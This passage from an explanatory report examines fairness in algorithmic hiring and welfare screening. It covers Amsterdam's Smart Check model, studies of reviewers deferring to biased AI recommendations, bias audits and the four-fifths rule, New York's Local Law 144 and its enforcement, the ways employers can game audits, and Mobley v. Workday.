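Many of these methods use data on people's race or sex, and critics object that this is itself discrimination. If an employer picks a model because it accepts more women, some man will miss an interview he would otherwise have had. His complaint seems much like that of a woman rejected by a prejudiced recruiter.

The objection is most persuasive against separate pass marks, which can give two people with the same score different results because of their group. Title VII has prohibited them in American employment tests since 1991. A defender might reply that if managers underrated one group, equal scores do not mean equal ability, so a single pass mark treats equally able people differently. But then the employer should improve its scoring, which requires evidence of how large the error is.

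Choosing between equally accurate models is easier to defend. The chosen model applies one rule to everybody, and nobody is entitled to the model that happens to favour him. A critic can still object that the employer chose the rule for its effect on groups. The US Supreme Court considered a related complaint in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones, and the court ruled for the firefighters who sued. But it said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. On that reasoning, an employer is safer searching for a fairer model before anyone applies than changing models after seeing who passed.

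The objection applies only weakly to editing activations. Builders need data on race to find the direction, but the edit makes the model respond less to race. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, the edit removed an advantage for Black and female candidates, so it does not always help the groups that critics expect. People who want decisions to ignore race have good reason to support the edit, because decisions often still depend on race after the label is deleted.

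### Pass marks and lotteries

The approval threshold can matter as much as the model. In the earlier postcode example, the bank's 85% threshold led it to approve 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. Lowering the threshold to 80% would close the gap because the bank would approve everyone. The share of its loans that default would rise from 10% to 15%. But 800 of the 1,000 additional borrowers would repay, so the bank would still gain unless a default cost it more than four times what it earned from a repaid loan. A bank that had chosen 85% because it sounded prudent would be turning down profitable loans, mostly to Black applicants.

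An employer with a fixed number of places cannot just lower its pass mark. But scores near the pass mark often differ by less than their margin of error, so ranking those applicants by score is close to arbitrary. Suppose an employer has 500 interview places, 400 applicants who clearly deserve one, and another 300 whose scores are too close to separate. It could fill the last 100 places by lottery among the 300.

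Such a lottery would reduce systemic exclusion. If ten employers used the same software and the same fixed line, all ten would reject the same 200 people. If each employer held its own lottery, each of the 300 people would have a (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, chance of losing all ten, so roughly five people would be expected to lose every time. Every employer would still fill its places with people it had no good reason to rank lower. The draws would have to be separate, because if the vendor gave each applicant one random number and reused it, the same people would lose everywhere.

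Some applicants would resent being rejected by lottery, though a one-point difference within the margin of error is also largely chance, and a fixed cutoff rejects the same unlucky people every time. More seriously, the lottery doesn't help anyone whom the software wrongly scores far below the cutoff. Giving low scorers a small chance too would help some of them, but it would also mean turning away applicants who are probably better.

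### Human reviewers

Employers often rely on a person to catch hiring software's mistakes. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected applicants only after human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well such review works. They asked 528 people online to pick three of five candidates for a job within four minutes. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants who rejected the fifth therefore had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other. Participants first chose without help, then did three more rounds with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers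 made these recommendations neutral in one round, moderately biased in another and severely biased in a third.

Participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally often when they received no recommendations or neutral ones. For high-status jobs, moderately biased recommendations favoured white candidates 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Participants favoured white candidates 90% of the time when the system recommended only white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them. Participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations chose candidates who defied stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

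The experiment may exaggerate how readily recruiters defer. The participants were not professional recruiters, and they lost nothing by following the advice because the four main candidates were equally good. Still, many real decisions near a pass mark are just as close, and recruiters are often in a hurry. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not solve the problem of deference.

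Kaya and Bogers found a better result among professional recruiters in an analysis of 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex. They compared the share of available women whom recruiters contacted with the share of available men, with a ratio of 1 meaning equal rates. On jobs where recruiters looked at the AI's recommendations, automatically contacting its top picks would have given a ratio of 0.71. The actual ratio was 0.79 for people the recruiters chose from the recommended list and 0.88 for those they then found through their own searches, or 0.85 overall. On jobs where they ignored the AI, the ratio was 0.81.

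The recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.81 may have little to do with the AI. The improvement from 0.71 to 0.85 is better evidence for human review because both figures cover the same jobs. A ratio below 1 does not prove bias, though, since the calculation does not adjust for who was suited to each job.

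Several differences between the two studies could explain why review helped in one and not the other. Jobindex's recruiters could not see names, looked at about 106 CVs per job and could search beyond the AI's list. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw names and had only five candidates and four minutes. Neither study shows which difference mattered most. An employer can still give reviewers enough time and let them look through the candidates the software rejected. It could also ask reviewers to form a view before they see the score.

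### People the system cannot judge well

Most of these methods need enough people in a group to measure how the system treats them. If 20 of an employer's 10,000 applicants are deaf and half of them pass, the margin of error on their pass rate is about 22 percentage points, so a search for a fairer model could easily miss a serious problem for them. Hiding names would not help them either if the system misheard their answers.

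These applicants need a different way to show what they can do. An employer that scores recorded interviews could offer written answers, or a live interview with a captioner or sign-language interpreter, and have a trained person assess the answers by the same criteria. D.K. says Intuit refused her request for a human captioner. The employer should offer the choice to everyone before the assessment starts, so that applicants don't have to disclose a disability or fail first to get it.

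Software can also pass a case to a person when its confidence is low, for example when a transcription program gives its transcript a low confidence score. This is useful as a backup but unreliable as the only protection, because if a program often mistranscribes deaf speakers, its confidence scores for them may also be wrong. Any alternative to the standard route has to be as good. If interviews with a captioner take place three weeks later, after the employer has filled most of the places, the applicants who need them face a new disadvantage.

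### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for checking welfare applications shows how these decisions can interact. Dutch officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud after using an algorithm to profile them for risk, and the national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city set out to do better.

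Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworkers' first check. It wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

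The designers took many of the recommended precautions. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, gave it 15 features, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. They also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients. The council persuaded them to drop some features, but in March 2022 it still asked the city to stop the project, calling the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

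The training data for Amsterdam's welfare fraud model were a weakness from the start. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city trained the model on past investigations and admitted that the label it used, "investigation worthy", was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

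The city also had to choose a measure of fairness. It wanted the same share of each group to face a wrongful investigation, counting everyone in the group and not just those the model flagged. The table shows how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
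| Wrongly flagged, out of those who should not have been | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, in the second row, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. On the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The measures conflict partly because the base rates differ. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones were labeled "investigation worthy".

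The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than others. The original model would therefore have created a new disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants.

To correct it, the designers changed how much each training case counted. In a simplified example, 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases are labelled as deserving investigation. Each labelled non-Western case then counts as 50/60, or 0.83, and each labelled Western case as 50/40, or 1.25. The weights are reversed for unlabelled cases, at 1.25 for non-Western and 0.83 for Western. Labelled cases now make up half the weighted total in each group, so features associated with a non-Western nationality are less useful for predicting the label.

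The correction removed most of the difference between nationalities on the test data. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the correction widened the gap between nationalities in the last row of the table. It also increased the disadvantage for full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

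From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on real applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and these investigations were barely more likely to find a problem than those the caseworkers had started. The city shelved the project in November 2023 because the model had not met its aims for fairness or efficiency.

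Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations. This fault is easy to correct, and it is unsurprising given how common the label was in the training data. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. It may have happened because the designers had fitted the weights to one set of applicants and the next set was different. The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern, because Lighthouse Reports relied on the city's calculations and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

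The city could not tell from the pilot whether the model was less fair than the caseworkers, whose mistakes had also fallen more often on women and Dutch applicants. The model had replaced the caseworkers completely. If they had kept checking a random tenth of the applications, the city could have compared their decisions with the model's.

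## Auditing a system that judges people

Amsterdam measured its model again on real applicants and discovered that the model's bias had reversed. An audit is a structured examination of this kind that compares a system's behaviour with a stated standard. Whoever sets up an audit has to make five choices, so two audits of the same product can reach opposite conclusions. The table gives a lenient and a demanding version of each choice.

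| Choice | Lenient version | Demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Who audits | A firm that the vendor picks and pays | A regulator, or a firm that a regulator assigns |
| With what access | Figures that the vendor supplies | The live system, its settings and its records |
| Against which standard | Publish the pass rates, whatever they are | Justify or remove any gap that is unlikely to be chance |
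| On which data | Applicants to other employers | The deployer's own recent applicants |
| Who sees the result | The client | Regulators, applicants and the public |

Stricter audits cost more, and vendors have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and applicants' data. An audit standard can cover more than pass rates. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for differences in outcomes between groups, the organisation's governance of the system, and its assessment of the risks.

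### Outcomes, experiments and inspection

An auditor can use an employer's records to compare how often each group passed. This comparison covers real applicants, with their own dialects and career breaks, at the pass mark the employer used. But pass rates alone cannot separate bias from differences in qualifications. The records also leave out people who gave up before finishing, such as the women in Avery and colleagues' experiment who did not complete a recorded interview.

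Experiments with invented applicants, such as paired tests, hold qualifications constant. A vendor can run them before the software judges anyone, and they need no data about real people's race or sex. They can also detect smaller gaps than comparisons of unrelated applicants can. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini accepted 48% of candidates and favoured Black names by 0.61 percentage points over 24,024 pairs. If the same rates had come from 24,024 Black and 24,024 white applicants with unrelated CVs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. The researchers could rule out chance because the two CVs in each pair were identical, which removed differences in qualifications. But such experiments only test the signals someone thought to vary. Törnberg found that the same models favoured Black names and marked down African American English, so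 a test that varied only names would have missed the penalty for dialect.

The third option is to inspect the model itself. This can reveal a problem such as the mortgage algorithm's rule about old addresses before the software rejects anyone. Inspection is much harder with large neural networks, though Karvonen and Marks had some success finding how several models represented race and sex. It also reveals little about how people use the scores, which was the source of the racial gap in Kentucky's courts.

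These methods work best together. If records show that older applicants pass less often, an experiment that changes only the graduation date can test whether age is the cause. An inspector can then look for the feature responsible.

### The four-fifths rule

American auditors who study outcomes usually calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC has called this "merely a rule of thumb", and a ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether an employer has discriminated.

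Suppose software selects 60% of men and 45% of women. The ratio is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, so the software fails. If it selects 50% of men and 48% of women, the ratio is 0.96 and it passes. Neither ratio reflects how many people applied. The last column of the table shows how often a gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance if the software treated men and women alike.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Chance of such a gap |
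|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | Fails | 53% |
| 200 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | Fails | 0.4% |
| 200 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | Passes | 76% |
| 20,000 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | Passes | Less than 0.01% |

With 20 applicants in each group, the failing software selected 12 men and 9 women, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more often than not. With 20,000 in each group, the passing software selected 400 fewer women than men, a gap that chance is very unlikely to produce. This gap does not prove bias, because the women may have been less qualified on average, but the employer ought to find out what caused it. An employer that looked only at the ratio would investigate the smaller case and ignore the larger one.

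The same problem affects tests of statistical significance when samples are small. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference. If the true rates are 60% and 45%, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 170 people in each group to reach 80% power. With 20 in each group, it would miss the difference roughly five times out of six. If the true rates are 50% and 48%, it needs about 9,800 in each group. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore reassuring only if the sample was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

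New York City's official example of an audit, which uses invented figures, shows how a four-fifths threshold can flag a gap that chance could easily produce and miss one that chance is less likely to produce. The software selects 215 of 412 white men, the highest rate of any group, and 7 of 17 Native American women. The women's selection rate is 0.789 times the white men's, which is below the threshold, but one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Black men, with 95 of 226 selected, pass with a ratio of 0.806. Yet chance would produce a gap as large as theirs only about 1.4% of the time, compared with about 37% for the Native American women's gap. The 1.4% figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the example compares 13 groups with the group that has the highest rate, and making more comparisons increases the likelihood that one will look significant by luck.

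The ratio can also hide a large difference when most people pass. If software passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, which passes, but women are five times as likely to be rejected. Gaps can also build up over several stages. If women's ratio is 0.85 at the CV screen, the online test and the interview, each stage passes by itself, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85³, or 0.61. The result of an audit can therefore depend on whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole process around it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York's rules do not specify which.

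### Groups that audits leave out

Separate comparisons by race and by sex can hide bias completely. Suppose software selects 60% of white men and Black women but only 40% of white women and Black men, and the four groups are equally large. It then selects 50% of each sex and 50% of each race, so the ratio of selection rates is 1.0 in both comparisons. The disparity appears only when the auditor compares combinations of race and sex.

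Overlapping groups quickly become small, however. Two sexes and seven racial categories make 14 groups, and adding three age bands and disability status makes 84. An employer with 5,000 applicants would then have an average of about 60 per group, too few to reliably detect even a gap between rates of 60% and 45%. Auditors can pool data from several years or several employers, but the software may have changed between years, and the employers may have used it differently.

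Unfair treatment of disabled people is especially hard to measure. A single category for disability would combine deaf applicants, who may have trouble with a recorded interview, with wheelchair users, who may have none. Separate categories would often contain only a few people each. Many applicants also don't disclose a disability for fear of discrimination, and US law generally bars employers from asking about it before making a job offer. An employer can learn more by paying people with different disabilities to try the assessment and report where it fails them. Such a trial might have revealed the missing captions that D.K. alleged at Intuit, but a handful of testers is too few to estimate a pass rate reliably.

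Privacy concerns make bias harder to measure for every group. An employer cannot compare outcomes by race without knowing applicants' race, but applicants may reasonably worry that the employer will use that information against them. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work*, a study of New York's law. One interviewee described clients who did not collect data on ethnicity or sex because it was sensitive, and who then wrongly concluded that their software could not be biased. Others said auditors often guessed people's race or sex from their names, although the city's rules forbid it. One client assumed that half of its applicants were women because half of the population is.

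EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health, but the AI Act includes a limited exception for detecting and correcting bias. A sensible compromise is to make questions about these traits voluntary, store the answers where recruiters and the software cannot access them, and let auditors use them only for testing. Publishing the results can also reveal how individuals did. If a report showed that none of three Native Hawaiian applicants passed, anyone who knew that one of them had applied would learn that person's result.

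Even with good safeguards, some people will decline to answer demographic questions, and an auditor should show how much this could change the result. Suppose software selects 50% of white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants (45%), a ratio of 0.90, and another 60 applicants did not give their race. If all 60 were Black and the software had rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 90 ÷ 260, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. If it had selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.15. Neither extreme is likely, but a range that wide shows the published 0.90 is imprecise.

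### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that score, classify or recommend people for jobs or promotions, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the previous year and the employer has published a summary of the results. At least ten business days beforehand, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

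The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it would allow an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. Publishing the ratios was meant to put pressure on employers and help applicants decide where to apply.

Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. Two employers could therefore use the same product, but only one would need an audit if it gave the score more weight than any other factor and the other employer did not.

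*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how the law was working. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and contacting employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

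These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, some may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, and others may have sent notices only to people who applied. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law. The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent retailers or call centres.

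In a later, more complete study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every published employer audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, but the two results are compatible because an audit can contain dozens of ratios, so many audits can have a low one even if low ratios are rare. The later study also covered many more audits.

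Missing data made even these results unreliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the others. Where the audits gave enough information, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible ratios as in the example above. In the worst case, about 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure would be 28%.

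The city has done little to check employers' compliance. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but an applicant rarely knows enough about an employer's software to file one. Mayuga (2025), then the department's commissioner, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and had not received many complaints.

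In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Operators at the city's 311 helpline misdirected 75% of the staff's test calls about hiring tools, so those calls never reached the department. A lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

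The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. But Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law by mid-2025, and the law still sets no minimum ratio for the department to enforce.

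### How to pass an audit without being fair

The easiest way to get a good result is to choose the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results" from a client's records. New York's rules also allow an employer to rely on data pooled from several users of a product, if it contributed some of its own or has never used the product before. Suppose ten employers pool their data, and each has the same numbers of male and female applicants as the others. Nine select 40% of both men and women, while the tenth selects 40% of men and 20% of women. The pooled rates are 40% for men and 38% for women, so the tenth employer can publish a ratio of women's to men's selection rates of 0.95 when its own is 0.50.

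New York's auditors may use test data if there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one case in which the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will usually pass the audit, whatever the real software does.

An employer can also benefit from the choice of categories and measures. New York lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The rule avoids publishing ratios based on only a few people, but software could reject every member of an omitted group without affecting the published results. The law also does not require auditors to examine age or disability.

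For software that produces a score, auditors in New York compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview as many as half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), from the audit firm Holistic AI, showed in *Local Law 144* that the median measure can underestimate bias in this way, including on real recruitment data. Auditors can solve this by calculating the ratio at the employer's actual pass mark and at several others.

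Audit results may not hold for a different version of the system. A vendor might submit last year's model, or test the current one with a plain instruction even though its customers add their own company descriptions. The racial gaps that Gao and colleagues measured changed from one OpenAI model to the next, and an annual audit could describe a model the employer stopped using months ago. An audit report should name the exact version, instructions and pass mark, and the employer should repeat the tests whenever one of them changes.

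If the result is still bad, an employer may be able to withhold it. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Lawyers may consider this the safer choice, because a published ratio below 0.8 can help someone sue for discrimination, while the city's fines are comparatively small. Published audits are therefore likely to show better results than audits of all the tools in use would.

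### Independence and access

New York's rules bar anyone who helped develop, sell or use a tool from auditing it, as well as anyone with a financial interest in the vendor or employer. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for finding problems may lose business. Groves and colleagues also heard that some companies had another of their own departments do the audit. Auditors disagreed about whether they should also advise clients. Some said that helping a client improve its data made for a better audit, while others compared this with financial auditing, where US law prohibits an auditor from providing certain other services to the same client.

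There is good evidence from pollution auditing that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally hired its own auditor. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, and pollution is easier to measure than fairness. But a regulator could adopt the same arrangement for hiring software by charging vendors a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

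Auditors also need access that the audited party does not control. In New York the legal duty falls on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data. Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that some vendors resisted handing it over and that confidentiality agreements blocked access. An auditor with full access to the records could choose the sample and spot applicants missing from it. An auditor with access to the live system could submit invented applicants without warning and compare the results with those from the version the vendor supplied for testing. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that vendors could let auditors test a model's internal workings through a secure connection, without giving them a copy of the model.

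Better access would make it harder to choose favourable data or versions, but missing information about applicants' race and groups as small as 17 people would still limit audits. Better access also would not oblige anyone to act on a bad result. A regulator would need the power to demand a justification or a correction, and ideally there would be a public register of audits so employers could not quietly remove them.

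### Audit duties in late 2026

Few laws outside New York City require an employer to have an outsider test its hiring software for bias. The EU's AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems, including recruitment software, to assess them before sale, but vendors of recruitment software will generally be able to do this themselves. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act will also require some deployers to assess effects on people's fundamental rights, but this duty applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders and some insurers, so most private employers will be exempt.

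The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already imposes another duty on employers. An organisation must carry out a data-protection impact assessment before it uses automated processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, including extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions about them, such as whom to hire. The employer can do the assessment itself and need not publish it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits, but only of very large online platforms and search engines. These include LinkedIn, but not an employer that screens applicants with its own software.

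Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required deployers of high-risk systems to complete annual impact assessments. The state postponed it until June 2026 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 and relies on notices, explanations and human review instead of mandatory impact assessments. Colorado's separate rules on insurers' algorithms have applied since November 2023, but Groves and colleagues note that these rules do not require independent audits.

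California requires a risk assessment rather than an outside audit. Since 1 January 2026, businesses covered by the state's privacy law have had to assess the risks before they start using automated technology to make significant decisions, including hiring decisions. They have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began earlier. The state's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, do not require employers to test for bias, but they make testing relevant to a discrimination claim. An employer that has tested its software carefully is therefore in a better position to defend itself.

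Illinois does not require employers to audit their software either. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain. An older Illinois law comes closer to an audit of outcomes. Employers that rely only on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to meet in person must report to the state every year the race and ethnicity of those they accept and reject. An employer can avoid this duty by giving a person even a small part in the decision.

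## Responsibility, appeal and correction

When an audit shows that software rejects people unfairly, someone still has to correct the harm. Suppose a supermarket rejects a deaf applicant after a recorded interview. Speech-recognition software garbled her answers, and a scoring product marked down the transcript. The supermarket offered no other kind of interview, and a recruiter approved the rejection without opening the recording. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, used the term "problem of many hands" for such a situation, in which so many people contribute to a harm that each can blame the others.

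| Party | What it controls | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the speech model | Training data | Train and test the model on deaf speakers |
| Vendor of the scoring product | How transcripts become scores | Test the scores on deaf speakers and warn customers |
| Deployer (the supermarket) | Pass mark and alternatives | Offer a live interview with a captioner |
| Recruiter | Final approval | Watch the recording first |

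The involvement of others does not excuse any of them, because any one of them could probably have prevented the rejection. But they may not be equally to blame. The developer may not have known that anyone would use its model to choose staff, whereas the supermarket knew that deaf people apply for its jobs.

The applicant needs one party that must answer her, and the sensible choice is the deployer, in this case the supermarket. She applied to the supermarket, which chose the software and benefits from it, and she may not know the vendor's name. A small employer may be unable to inspect a vendor's product, and would then pay for faults it had no way to find. That is a good reason to let it recover the cost from the vendor, but it should still have to answer the applicant.

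Some states are writing similar rules into law. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot use an automated system as a defense against a discrimination claim. CBIA's *Connecticut Regulates AI in Employment Decision Making* explains that an employer may be responsible even if another company's platform produced the output. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing, but *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) says such testing does not guarantee protection. Colorado's new law will divide liability between developers and deployers. The lawyer Lynn Parker Dupree notes that the split depends on the system's intended use, so an employer that ranks applicants with a tool meant for scheduling would presumably bear more of the liability.

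### The official who signs off

Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn that an official "would much prefer to blame the AI" for a difficult decision that turns out badly. Suppose a caseworker reviews 100 benefit claims that software has flagged as fraudulent. She thinks 30 of the flags are mistaken, and she is right about 25. Overriding all 30 would spare 25 honest people and let five fraudulent claims through. If her managers investigate only overrides that go wrong, she will face five reprimands for overriding the flags and none for leaving them in place.

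Managers can change a reviewer's incentive to accept the system's flags by checking a random sample of the flags she accepted as well as those she overrode, and judging her on mistakes in both. But it would be unfair to blame a reviewer who has 400 files to approve in a day. The manager who set that workload is more responsible than she is. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone".

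### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American case on whether a vendor is also responsible. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023, but not the employers that had rejected him.

Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) sets out Mobley's original claims against Workday. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and never received an offer. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., and another was for a job he was already doing as a contractor. He alleged intentional and unintentional discrimination based on race, age and disability. His CV named Morehouse College, which is historically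 Black, and his 1995 graduation, which hinted at his age. He also alleged that personality tests on the platform disadvantaged people with depression.

US employment discrimination laws mainly bind employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. But in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. An agent can be liable when an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. According to Seyfarth, Lin accepted that spreadsheets and email systems are not agents, because employers do not delegate that kind of responsibility to them. She gave the hypothetical example of a vendor that deliberately screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without telling its customers. The customers would not have intended to discriminate, so unless the vendor could be held liable, there might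 be no one liable for the intentional discrimination.

Lin also declined to distinguish between software and human decision-makers, because doing so could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Her reasoning resembles the argument that human duties carry over to the machine's role. But she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting intent, and she rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

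Mobley then asked to bring the age claim as a collective action on behalf of other applicants, who would have to opt in rather than being included automatically, as they normally are in a class action. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed lawyers to notify applicants aged 40 and over. Workday argued that employers used its tools differently and that applicants had different qualifications. Lin replied that the applicants shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged people over 40. If it did, all of them had to compete "on unequal footing", even those who would have been rejected anyway. She applied a lenient standard because the order only led to people being told about the case, and Workday could challenge the collective later.

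HR Dive reported that in March 2026 Lin confirmed that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees. Bussing thinks commentators exaggerated the importance of that order (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). Workday also argued that California's anti-discrimination law could not apply to applicants and jobs in other states. Lin rejected this argument on 22 June 2026, holding that the plaintiffs had alleged enough of a connection to California by claiming that Workday designed and ran its tools from its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

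The June ruling matters for the problem of many hands because Lin held that, under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in unlawful conduct. Workday had argued that an agent could be liable only if its customers were, but Lin relied on a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court. She also allowed Jill Hughes to proceed with a claim that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

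Workday denies all the claims. It told HR Dive that its tools consider only job qualifications, that it tests them rigorously, and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined.

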